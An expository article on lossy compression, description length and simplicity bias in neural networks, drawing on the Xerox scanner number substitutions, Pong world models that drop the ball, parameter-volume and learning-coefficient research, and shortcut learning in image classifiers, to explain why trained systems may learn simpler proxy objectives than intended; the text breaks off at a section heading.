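# Lossy compression and simplicity bias in learned systems: why a model may pursue a simpler objective than its designers intended

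## What are lossy compression and simplicity bias?

Lossy compression replaces something with a shorter description from which the original can be only approximately recovered. Training fits a machine learning system to examples, and when several solutions fit about equally well, it tends to find one with a short description. This tendency is called simplicity bias. The first idea comes from information theory and the second from the study of neural networks, but both bear on the same practical problem. A learned system keeps the detail that its training rewards and loses much of the rest, so it may end up with a simpler rule than its designers intended. The simpler rule and the intended one give the same answers on most of the training examples, so the difference is easy to miss.

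### Rate, distortion and tolerance

A lossless format such as ZIP or PNG shortens a file by encoding repetition more briefly, and the user can recover every byte. JPEG is lossy, so some of the original data may not be recoverable. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, the Princeton researcher Henry Conklin writes that a typical phone picture takes up about 25 megabytes when every pixel's red, green and blue values are stored, and about 3 megabytes as a JPEG. JPEG saves some of that space by discarding fine variation in colour, to which the eye is not very sensitive.

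The rate of such a scheme is the number of bits it keeps, and the distortion is the error that results from discarding the rest. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, asked how few bits suffice if the error must stay below some limit. Call that limit the distortion tolerance, ε. The answer is a function of ε:

R(ε) = the minimum of I(X; X̂), over all schemes whose average error d(X, X̂) is at most ε

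Here X is the original, X̂ is the reconstruction, d is the chosen measure of error, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the reconstruction carries about the original. Raising the tolerance ε never increases the number of bits required. If ε = 0 and d is positive whenever X̂ differs from X, the compression is lossless.

How well lossy compression works depends on the error measure d. JPEG and MP3 work because their designers chose measures that suit human eyes and ears. Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would likely lose the only information in the signal.

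### The Xerox scanners

On 24 July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel found that a Xerox office machine had changed the room sizes on a scanned construction plan. One room was labelled about 22 square metres, and a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. Text recognition was off, so the machine was only supposed to save a picture of the page. It had also changed a 65 to an 85 in a cost table, which was noticed because such tables usually list figures in ascending order.

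Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, attributes the altered numbers to how the machines wrote files in JBIG2, a standard format for scanned text. The software cut the page into small patches, grouped the patches that matched closely, stored one patch for each group and reused it across the page. If a 6 was grouped with 8s, the page showed a clean, sharp 8 in its place. Lossless JBIG2 uses the same grouping but also stores the difference between each original patch and the stored patch that replaces it. Xerox seems to have left that correction out. Heavy JPEG compression visibly degrades a picture, but these pages looked fine.

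The machines had three quality settings: "normal", "higher" (the factory default) and "highest". In Xerox's first statement, principal engineer Francis Tse attributed the problem to low quality and resolution settings and pointed to an on-screen warning about character substitution beside the "normal" option. On 7 August, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin told customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would not see the problem with the factory defaults.

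That was wrong. Kriesel reproduced the errors on "higher" at a resolution of 300 dots per inch, and then on "highest". *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reports altered numbers in all three modes, which produced files of 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes. On 11 August Dastin conceded that a software bug kept the two better settings from ruling out substitution, though they made it much less likely. Xerox (2013) stated in a question-and-answer sheet that the problem affected only scanning into digital files, not printing, copying or traditional fax. The first patches came out on 22 August.

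The case involves two faults. In "normal" mode, substitution was a documented side effect of making files small. In the other two modes, a bug caused the same kind of loss in files that customers had good reason to trust. Quality here was a compression setting, which controls how much detail a system keeps, and tripling the file size did not remove the error. The software compared the shapes of marks on paper, so it could treat a 6 and an 8 as close, but an architect needs to tell them apart.

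### A ball of sixteen pixels

The same thing can happen without a bug. Suppose a video game is drawn on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all, with a ball four pixels wide and four high. The ball covers 16 pixels, or 0.39% of the image. If an encoder may get 1% of the pixels wrong, or 40 pixels, it can leave the ball out and use less than half of its allowance. It can even draw the ball in the wrong place and stay within the limit, because 16 wrong pixels where the ball should be and 16 where it should not make 32, or 0.78% of the image.

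Leaving out the ball's position saves only about 12 bits, since a ball of that size has 61 × 61 = 3,721 possible positions. An encoder that minimizes bits within its tolerance will still leave it out, even though in a game like Pong it is the information the player needs most.

In the systems that matter here, the encoder is a neural network. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights; a large language model has billions. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is on the training examples. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small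 step downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this many times, usually on small random batches of examples. No one writes a 1% tolerance into the procedure. But if the loss averages the error over all pixels, a missing ball hardly raises it, and the steps that would put the ball back are small beside those that improve the background.

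Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much this can hurt an agent's performance. They trained an agent to play Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and then showed it the game only through an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into a short code and redraws the frame from it. The agent averaged 14 points on real frames but −8 on the redrawn ones, because the ball is so small that it had little effect on the autoencoder's loss. When the researchers weighted each pixel's error by its influence on the agent's decisions, the score rose to 4. Adding a penalty for redrawn frames that changed the agent's output brought the score back to 14.

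Similar losses occur in world models, networks that predict the next frames of a game from earlier frames and the player's actions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) reports that its model's most common source of failure was very small but highly relevant objects, such as bullets, which tended to vanish in two of the games. In *Drama* (2024), a small world model frequently left out the ball in Breakout, while a larger version included it in most frames.

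Size is only part of the explanation. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) added an extra loss on the ball's pixels alone, then trained new players entirely inside the resulting world models. The players' average score in real Pong rose by 5.8 to 12 points in four of five designs. The fifth stayed at the minimum of −21 because its main fault was a poor response to the player's actions. None of the five came close to the maximum score of 21.

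Developers also can't rely on pixel error to find the prediction errors that matter most. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) tested world models of Atari games at 64 by 64 pixels by replacing selected moments of their predictions with real frames. Moments when the player earned a reward or the game ended had, if anything, slightly less pixel error than the rest, but replacing them removed a median of 70% of the error in the predicted total reward. Replacing the same number of moments, chosen for having the largest squared pixel error, removed 15%, slightly less than replacing moments chosen at random.

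### Description length and the two-part code

A rule, like an image, takes bits to write down. Its description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a given code, so the length depends on the code. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to copy out, but very few to write as a program that prints "01" half a million times. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so measuring complexity in practice requires a computable substitute.

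One family of stand-ins goes back to Jorma Rissanen, who in 1978 introduced the two-part code and with it the principle of minimum description length. As Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put the principle, the best explanation of some data is the one given by their shortest description. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, set the code out as a message from Alice to Bob. Both hold the same inputs x, say a pile of photographs, but only Alice knows the labels y. She first sends a model with parameters θ, and then whatever Bob still needs to get every label right. The total is

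L(θ) − log₂ Q_θ(y | x)

and Alice picks the θ that makes it smallest. L(θ) is the number of bits for the model. Q_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the true labels, so a label that the model finds as likely as not costs one bit, and a label it predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example from image classification, in which a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds in the pictures have water behind them. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of each kind. Without a model, recording the labels takes 1,000 bits. A rule based only on the background is right 90% of the time, which reduces the labels to 469 bits. If the rule itself takes 200 bits to write, the total is 669.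 A rule about beaks, feathers and feet makes no mistakes but takes 900 bits. The background rule therefore gives the smaller total, although it is wrong about 100 birds. With enough additional photographs, the rule about the birds' features would give the smaller total instead.

The two-part code is lossless because Bob recovers every label. If Alice sends only the first part, Bob has a rule that gets 100 labels wrong, which is a lossy description of the labels. A simple model can be seen as the same kind of description, one that omits exceptions judged not to justify the extra bits needed to record them.

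A network's weights are continuous numbers, so Alice has to round them, and as Yang and colleagues note, the precision she chooses changes the trade-off. Different descriptions can also yield the same function, so *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines a function's description length as the length of the shortest description that yields it. If sender and receiver agree on a network design beforehand, that design makes some hypotheses shorter to describe than others, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out. "Simple" therefore means simple for a particular kind of network, which may not match what a person finds simple.

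Plain gradient descent minimises only the second part of the sum and does not penalise L(θ). Marty and colleagues model a trained network as if it minimised both parts, and test that idealisation experimentally. Whether real networks favour short descriptions is therefore an empirical question, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do.

### Data, representations and weights

People who say that a network "compresses" may mean several things, one of which is that it compresses its training data. Conklin describes a language model as a lossy compression of tens of terabytes of training text into weights on the order of gigabytes, from which one can recover the general shape of the text and some of its facts.

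They may instead mean the internal representation of a single input, the numbers that a layer computes when the network reads one sentence or sees one frame. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measure this kind of compression. For an input X, a target Y and a representation Z, the best representation minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

The first term is the rate, the information that Z keeps about the input. The second rewards information about the target, and β sets the weight of that reward. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model, the representations first expanded and then slowly approached the theoretical limit, where they would keep only the information that helps predict the text that follows. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters compressed little late in training. Researchers studying small networks had earlier disagreed about whether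 such compression is general, or necessary for good performance on new data.

Or they may mean the weights, whose cost is the L(θ) of the two-part code.

A result about one of these does not automatically hold for another, as two extreme cases show. A network that copies its input to its output has a very short description and discards nothing. A network that has memorised a yes-or-no label for each of a million random images needs a very long description, although its final representation of each image is a single bit. Yang and colleagues cite an encoder much like the second network, which memorises the training set and still looks compressed by the classical measure.

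They also prove a link, which runs in one direction only. Write Xᵐ for the m training inputs, Zᵐ for their representations and φ for the encoder, the part of the network that computes them. Then

I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ) ≤ I(Xᵐ; Zᵐ | φ) + I(Xᵐ; φ), and I(Xᵐ; φ) ≤ the average of L(θ)

The term I(Xᵐ; φ) measures how much the encoder depends on the particular examples it was trained on, and weights with a short code keep it small. Such weights do not similarly limit the other term, which measures how much detail a given encoder keeps about each input. So rounding a game-playing network's weights to fewer digits does not necessarily remove the ball from its representations, and finding that representations shrink during training does not establish that the network has learned a simple rule.

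### Intended and apparent objectives

The intended objective is what the designers want a system to do. The apparent objective is what the system seems to pursue, judging only by its behaviour. A proxy is a rule or goal that matches the intended objective on most training cases but differs from it elsewhere, as the background rule does for birds. A distinguishing case is an input for which the proxy and the intended objective require different behaviour, such as a duck on a lawn.

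Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car fast while avoiding pedestrians, in a town where people crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. When they moved it to a town where people walked into the road looking at their phones, the car ran them over. In the first town, "drive fast and avoid people" and "drive fast and watch the traffic lights and other cars" had required nearly the same driving. This example does not show how often training produces agents with such substitute goals.

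The collisions show that the agent had not learned what its designers wanted, but not what it had learned instead. The network may have dropped pedestrians from its internal representation, as the autoencoder dropped the ball, even though its input marked them as a separate class of object. It may represent them but assign no penalty to hitting them. Or it may assign a penalty but predict, from what it saw in training, that a person at the kerb will wait. The researchers also generated scenes in which the agent expected a low reward, and found cars, traffic lights and intersections but no imminent collision with a person. This evidence from inside the network suggests that such collisions had little effect on the reward the agent expected, but it cannot distinguish a missing representation from a missing penalty.

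Good performance also doesn't show that an agent's internal model of the world is accurate. Lu and colleagues reproduced an agent called STORM, which scored 18.7 in real Pong. When they trained a new agent from scratch inside STORM's frozen world model, it scored −21, the lowest possible score. They suggest that the world model may only need to be roughly accurate near the agent's current style of play, as long as new data from the real game keep correcting it.

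Behaviour can also change while the agent stays the same. The Pong player that fell from 14 points to −8 had the same weights in both sets of games. Someone who watched only the second set might have concluded that the player was not trying to return the ball.

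## Why do trained networks favour simple solutions?

One explanation is that simple functions take up far more of the space of parameter settings than complex ones do, so a search that stops once it fits the data will usually stop at a simple function. Another is that gradient descent learns broad patterns before fine ones, and training may end before it learns the fine ones. Both explanations can be true. Most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than current language models.

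### Counting parameter settings

A network's parameters determine its output for every input, and therefore the function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study this relation, which they call the parameter-function map, in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

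The effect appears even in a single unit. Suppose it takes one input x, which is 0 or 1, and answers yes if wx + t is above zero. It can compute four functions: always yes, always no, repeat the input, and reverse the input. If w and t are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, each of the two constant functions comes up 3/8 of the time and each of the others 1/8. Random parameters therefore give a constant function three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if all four functions were equally likely.

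The number of weight settings that produce each function can vary more in larger networks. A function that ignores most of its input leaves many weights free. For instance, if a unit's output is always zero, the weights that carry it onward can take any value. A function with many exceptions needs many weights to take particular values together, and each requirement rules out some of the possible settings.

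Valle Pérez and colleagues connect this to description length through a bound from algorithmic information theory. Write P(f) for the probability that random parameters produce the function f. Then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

where K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The reasoning is that anyone who knows the network's design could, in principle, list its functions from most to least probable and give the shortest codes to those at the top. A function of probability P(f) then needs about log₂ 1/P(f) bits, so a function that takes up a lot of space must have a short description. The converse does not follow. A function may have a short description and still take up little space. Nor does the bound prove that a particular network is biased at all, which is why the researchers went on to measure it.

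The last step brings in the training data. As an idealisation, suppose that training lands with equal probability on every parameter setting that fits the training set S. Then for each function f that fits,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Two functions that both fit keep the ratio they had before training. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's description length, a rule that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less likely, even if it is the intended one. A proxy that makes mistakes in training is a different case, because enough data can tip the balance towards the more complex rule, as Marty and colleagues predict.

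### Networks with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) with a network small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. They measured a function's complexity by how well a Lempel-Ziv method, related to the one in ZIP files, compresses its list of 128 outputs.

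Every frequently drawn function had low complexity. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7 r), so the most common one appears in about one in 89 draws. Extrapolating this rule to all 2^128 functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though 10 billion draws can reveal only the most common functions. The researchers also found that more probable functions tended to be simpler in a four-layer image network labelling 1,000 photographs, though they used a different measure of complexity.

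This left open whether the bias causes good performance or merely accompanies it, because nobody had been able to change the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it by varying the random starting weights of networks that use the tanh activation function. Each unit in a network passes its total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, while tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. In tanh networks, the bias towards simple functions weakens as the starting weights become more spread out. The researchers varied this spread, σ, from 1 to 8 in ten-layer networks with seven yes-or-no inputs.

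The researchers gave each network the correct answers for 64 of the 128 input combinations, trained it until it made no mistakes on them, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ = 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

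The researchers trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starts on each of three targets. With σ = 1, the function that training reached most often was typically simpler than the target, although it matched the target on every training example. With σ = 8, the functions were typically more complex than the target. So a strong bias toward simplicity can lead a network to learn a simpler function than its designers intended, even when the training answers contain no errors.

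In the network with σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this bias was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity has roughly the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues measured something close to this at σ = 1. If probabilities fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, the functions at one level of complexity would together be 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as those at a level 100 bits simpler.

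Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the learned functions would be without running the training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function that complex by the chance that the best-matching functions at that level fit the training data. The predictions tracked the results of gradient descent across three targets and several sizes of training set. On standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, a larger spread of starting weights again gave more complex random functions and worse test accuracy. Those networks were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence there is only that the pattern was similar.

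### The local learning coefficient

The seven-input experiments assign a parameter setting to a function only if all 128 answers match. Language models output probabilities, which almost never match exactly, so the count needs a tolerance. Take a trained setting w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds that of w* by at most ε. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, describes this volume for small ε:

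V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The constants c and m also depend on the solution, but λ matters most as ε shrinks, so V(ε) ~ ε^λ to leading order.

Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum in each of d directions. The parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum then form a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε and whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2. With two parameters, λ is 1. If one of them has no effect on the loss, λ is 1/2. If, in addition, the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance in the other direction, λ is 1/4. Networks have many directions with little or no effect on the loss, so their λ can be far below d/2.

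In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues turn this volume into a description length. Let W be the volume of the whole parameter space. It holds about W / V(ε) regions of size V(ε), and naming one of them takes log₂(W / V(ε)) bits. Putting in the volume law and keeping only the term that grows fastest as ε shrinks gives

code length ≈ λ log₂(1/ε)

Halving the tolerance thus requires λ more bits. At ε = 0.01, a solution with λ = 2 takes about 13 bits and one with λ = 10 takes about 66. At ε = 0.1, they take about 7 and 33, so loosening the tolerance cuts the simpler solution's advantage from 53 bits to 27. If the constants are equal, the simpler solution occupies 10^16 times the volume of the other at ε = 0.01 and 10^8 times at ε = 0.1. These are leading-order figures, and the omitted constants could change them considerably.

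With n training examples, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, because a finer description of the model would add more bits than it saves in encoding the data. The part of the message that describes the model then grows as λ log n.

A less formal version of the argument applies to rounding. If the d weights are rounded to a grid, each grid cell should be no larger than the region of acceptable settings. That requires about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, so a solution with a higher LLC needs finer rounding for the same tolerance.

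Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. In the quantization test, the researchers rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding, and the relation was nearly linear over long stretches of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the factorization test, they replaced the weight matrices in selected layers with products of smaller matrices. Checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly could not be compressed as far in this test either, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training.

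The straight-line fits exclude some checkpoints, and the researchers dropped a few others because they suspected training instability or because their rounding method failed. In most of the models, the LLC also rises steadily during training, so it would correlate with anything else that rises during training. The LLC estimates are uncertain because they depend on the sampling settings. They also came out in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, which the researchers list as a problem. At a tolerance ε of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the leading term would imply that an entire language model needs a few hundred bits, while the rounding scheme uses more than one bit per weight. The test supports using the LLC to compare checkpoints of the same model, but not to calculate how many bits a model needs.

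### Simple patterns first

The rising LLC means that Pythia's solutions became more complex during training. Urdshals and colleagues cite a similar result in a toy network, where the loss fell as the LLC rose. This leads to the explanation based on timing, which is that a trained network's simplicity depends partly on the path it took through training.

The best-known example is spectral bias. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews results showing that networks often learn the low-frequency parts of a target function, which change slowly as the input changes, before the high-frequency parts, which change quickly. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues, who found that early in training a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, could account for most of what a highly non-linear network was doing. The network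 learned more complex functions later.

A very small network without activation functions shows how gradient descent can produce such an order. Suppose the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and that the data call for a total multiplier of s. If the two weights start equal and small, and training takes small steps, their product u follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate set by the pattern's strength s. If two separate patterns have strengths 1 and 0.1 and both start from u = 0.0001, the strong pattern is half learned at time 4.6 and the weak one at time 34.5. At time 4.6, the weak pattern has reached 0.25% of its final value.

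Between the two rises, the loss hardly moves. The network is near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero although some directions still lead downhill. Training can pass through a series of these plateaus, with the network learning another pattern after each one, a process called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose that this process explains simplicity bias across several network designs, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies the harder case of deep networks with activation functions.

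The order in which the network learns the patterns in this example depends on how much each contributes to the loss, which is not the same as how short its description is. The weak pattern accounts for about 1% of the initial loss and takes more than seven times as long to learn. The sixteen-pixel ball also contributes little to the loss, so training may end before the network learns to draw it.

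Some functions have no simpler pattern for a network to learn first. A parity function asks whether an odd number of k particular inputs are on. If the inputs are random and independent, knowing any k − 1 of them doesn't help predict the answer, so no partial rule lowers the loss. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard networks did learn such functions. The number of steps they needed grew roughly as the total number of inputs raised to a power proportional to k. The improvement came suddenly, but a signal in the network had been building up while the loss stayed flat. The paper also reports a 2026 result on transformers, the design behind most language models. Their simplicity bias is so strong that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn the underlying function.

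The timing explanation helps explain why networks learn proxies. Once a simple rule has removed most of the loss, little gradient remains to push the network towards a fuller one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* also covers work by Shah and colleagues, who gave networks two features that were each sufficient to classify the data. One feature needed only a single straight boundary to separate the classes, and the other needed several. The networks relied on the first even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin, so margin size alone doesn't explain which feature they used.

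### How the bias depends on the design

Mingard and colleagues changed the bias by spreading out the starting weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) showed that this bias also depends on a network's components, and they reject the idea that networks have an inherent simplicity bias. They gave networks of many designs random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured how high the output's frequencies were, how high an order of polynomial was needed to represent it, and how well it compressed.

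ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the weights or the number of layers increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduced complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside the network, made complexity almost independent of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as transformer attention layers do, increased complexity. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity.

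The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies, so its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. This suggests that gradient descent alone does not supply the bias that makes ordinary networks work.

In one experiment relevant to shortcuts, they trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits next to a band of colour, where both the digit and the strength of the colour indicated the right answer. They then tested the networks on pictures in which only one of the two was informative. In tanh, sine and Gaussian networks, they could adjust the simplicity bias by multiplying the inputs to each activation function. With a small multiplier, the networks relied on colour. Accuracy on the digits was highest with a moderate multiplier and fell again with a larger one.

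So simplicity bias depends on a network's design, and designers can change it, but it is not unusual. Transformers contain residual connections, layer normalization and activation functions similar to ReLU, which together offset attention's effect on the bias. When Teney and colleagues generated text from 1,000 untrained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the sequences were relatively simple on average, and replacing the activation function changed how simple they were. Most of their other experiments used small networks.

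In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) optimised the shape of the activation function along with the network, to find which shape suited each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended near a smooth variant already in common use, and accuracy hardly improved. When the networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number, the new activation functions clearly helped, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, where standard networks often do worse than decision trees, the new functions closed the gap. In tabular data, a small change in one entry, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and a bias towards smooth functions makes that hard to learn.

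### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity can shift by up to a constant between programming languages. This constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but for rules of a few dozen bits it can be larger than the difference in complexity between two rules and can change which one counts as simpler.

Another experiment in *Neural Redshift* shows that a rule people find simple can be hard for a network to learn. The task was to add up a list of whole numbers, each from 0 to 15, take the remainder after division by M, and determine whether it was at most M/2. This rule takes one line to write for any M. A ReLU network learned it with M = 10. With M = 7 or 4, the answer flips more often as the sum increases, and the network fitted all its training examples but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues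 tuned them to favour more complex functions.

A related difficulty is that the LLC measures simplicity by volume, so a solution counts as simple if it tolerates a lot of imprecision in its parameters. If "simple" meant only "large in volume", it would be true by definition that networks chosen by volume are simple.

The experiments on seven-input networks avoid this circularity because they measure complexity separately from volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's frequency also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it, and with two measures of how easily its output changes when an input changes. The measures broadly agreed but differed on some functions. These results support a measurable tendency of a given kind of network towards functions that are smooth, regular and compressible. They do not justify concluding that a rule will be easy for a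 network to learn because it can be stated in a short English sentence, and this applies to goals such as "get a high score" as much as to arithmetic.

### Random sampling and gradient descent

The volume account treats training as a random draw from all the settings that fit the data. But gradient descent starts from one point and follows slopes, so it could favour some regions for reasons unrelated to their size. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) examined stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, which uses a batch of the data at each step. The researchers estimated how often SGD ends at each function and how often random sampling would, given the same training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed well to a first approximation, with smaller differences.

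Later work disputed how small those differences are. The volume hypothesis holds that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more of parameter space than those that do badly. A direct test is to guess parameters at random until some fit, then check their accuracy on new data. Chiang and colleagues (2022) reported that guessing did about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed that result to flaws in the setup and found that guessing did worse. They could test only up to 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed grows so fast with the size of the training set.

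Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples by replacing blind guessing with a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. They used the walk to estimate how many settings produce each level of test accuracy. The table gives the percentage of new images that their basic network classified correctly in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

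| Training images | MNIST, random sampling | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random sampling | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

With 30 images, gradient descent found settings far better than typical ones. As the training set grew, its advantage fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. But in a deeper network trained on digits, the gap narrowed to 8 points at 300 images and then widened to nearly 13 at 600. Every weight in these networks was either +1 or −1, and the largest network had about 152,000 weights, so it is uncertain whether the gap would close in ordinary networks.

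A mathematical result suggests that no single answer will cover all network designs. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial measurements. They proved that, under certain conditions, guessing gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than ignoring the data. They also proved that, for a version without activation functions, guessing improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent did well throughout. Volume therefore cannot explain the success of training in some networks, and gradient descent must contribute to it.

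Other evidence for the volume hypothesis doesn't depend on guessing. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones, obtained by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. The poisoned solutions still fit the original data but do badly on new data. Differences in volume can explain why ordinary training never reaches them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which only loss and volume matter, as unrealistic, and also sets out weaker versions.

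The dispute therefore concerns how much gradient descent adds to the bias in random networks, and does not challenge that bias itself. These experiments score solutions on new data from the same source as the training data, where a proxy and the intended rule mostly agree, so designers cannot tell from better test accuracy which of the two gradient descent has found. Large language models are even further removed from the experiments, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias of a random network.

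## How much data does a complex solution need to beat a shortcut?

A network that can use a simple shortcut should switch to a more complex rule once its training set contains enough examples on which the shortcut fails. The number it needs is roughly the extra bits needed to describe the complex rule, divided by the bits that the rule saves on each label. If the shortcut never fails in training, no amount of data of the same kind is enough.

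### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Before 2020, researchers had several names for this problem, including the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought the cases together and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere. Some image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there.

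Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network on a toy set of images in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network sorted new images of this kind correctly, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned the positions. People would sort the images by shape, but sorting by position fits the training images equally well, as does sorting by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used the position shortcut.

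In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how completely a network can ignore a useful feature. They joined handwritten digits to small photographs, so that every image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, classified new ones almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the photographs instead did not change accuracy, even though a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly.

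In the experiments on artificial data mentioned earlier, the classes alternate in bands along each complex feature, so a seven-band feature needs six thresholds, while the simple feature needs one. When one simple feature and 249 banded ones all predicted the label perfectly, the network used only the simple one.

In another test, the simple feature could give the right answer in only 95% of cases, while each of 49 seven-band features gave it every time. Networks of six sizes, trained on 40,000 examples, still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. The researchers had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples scored about 100%.

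### The crossover

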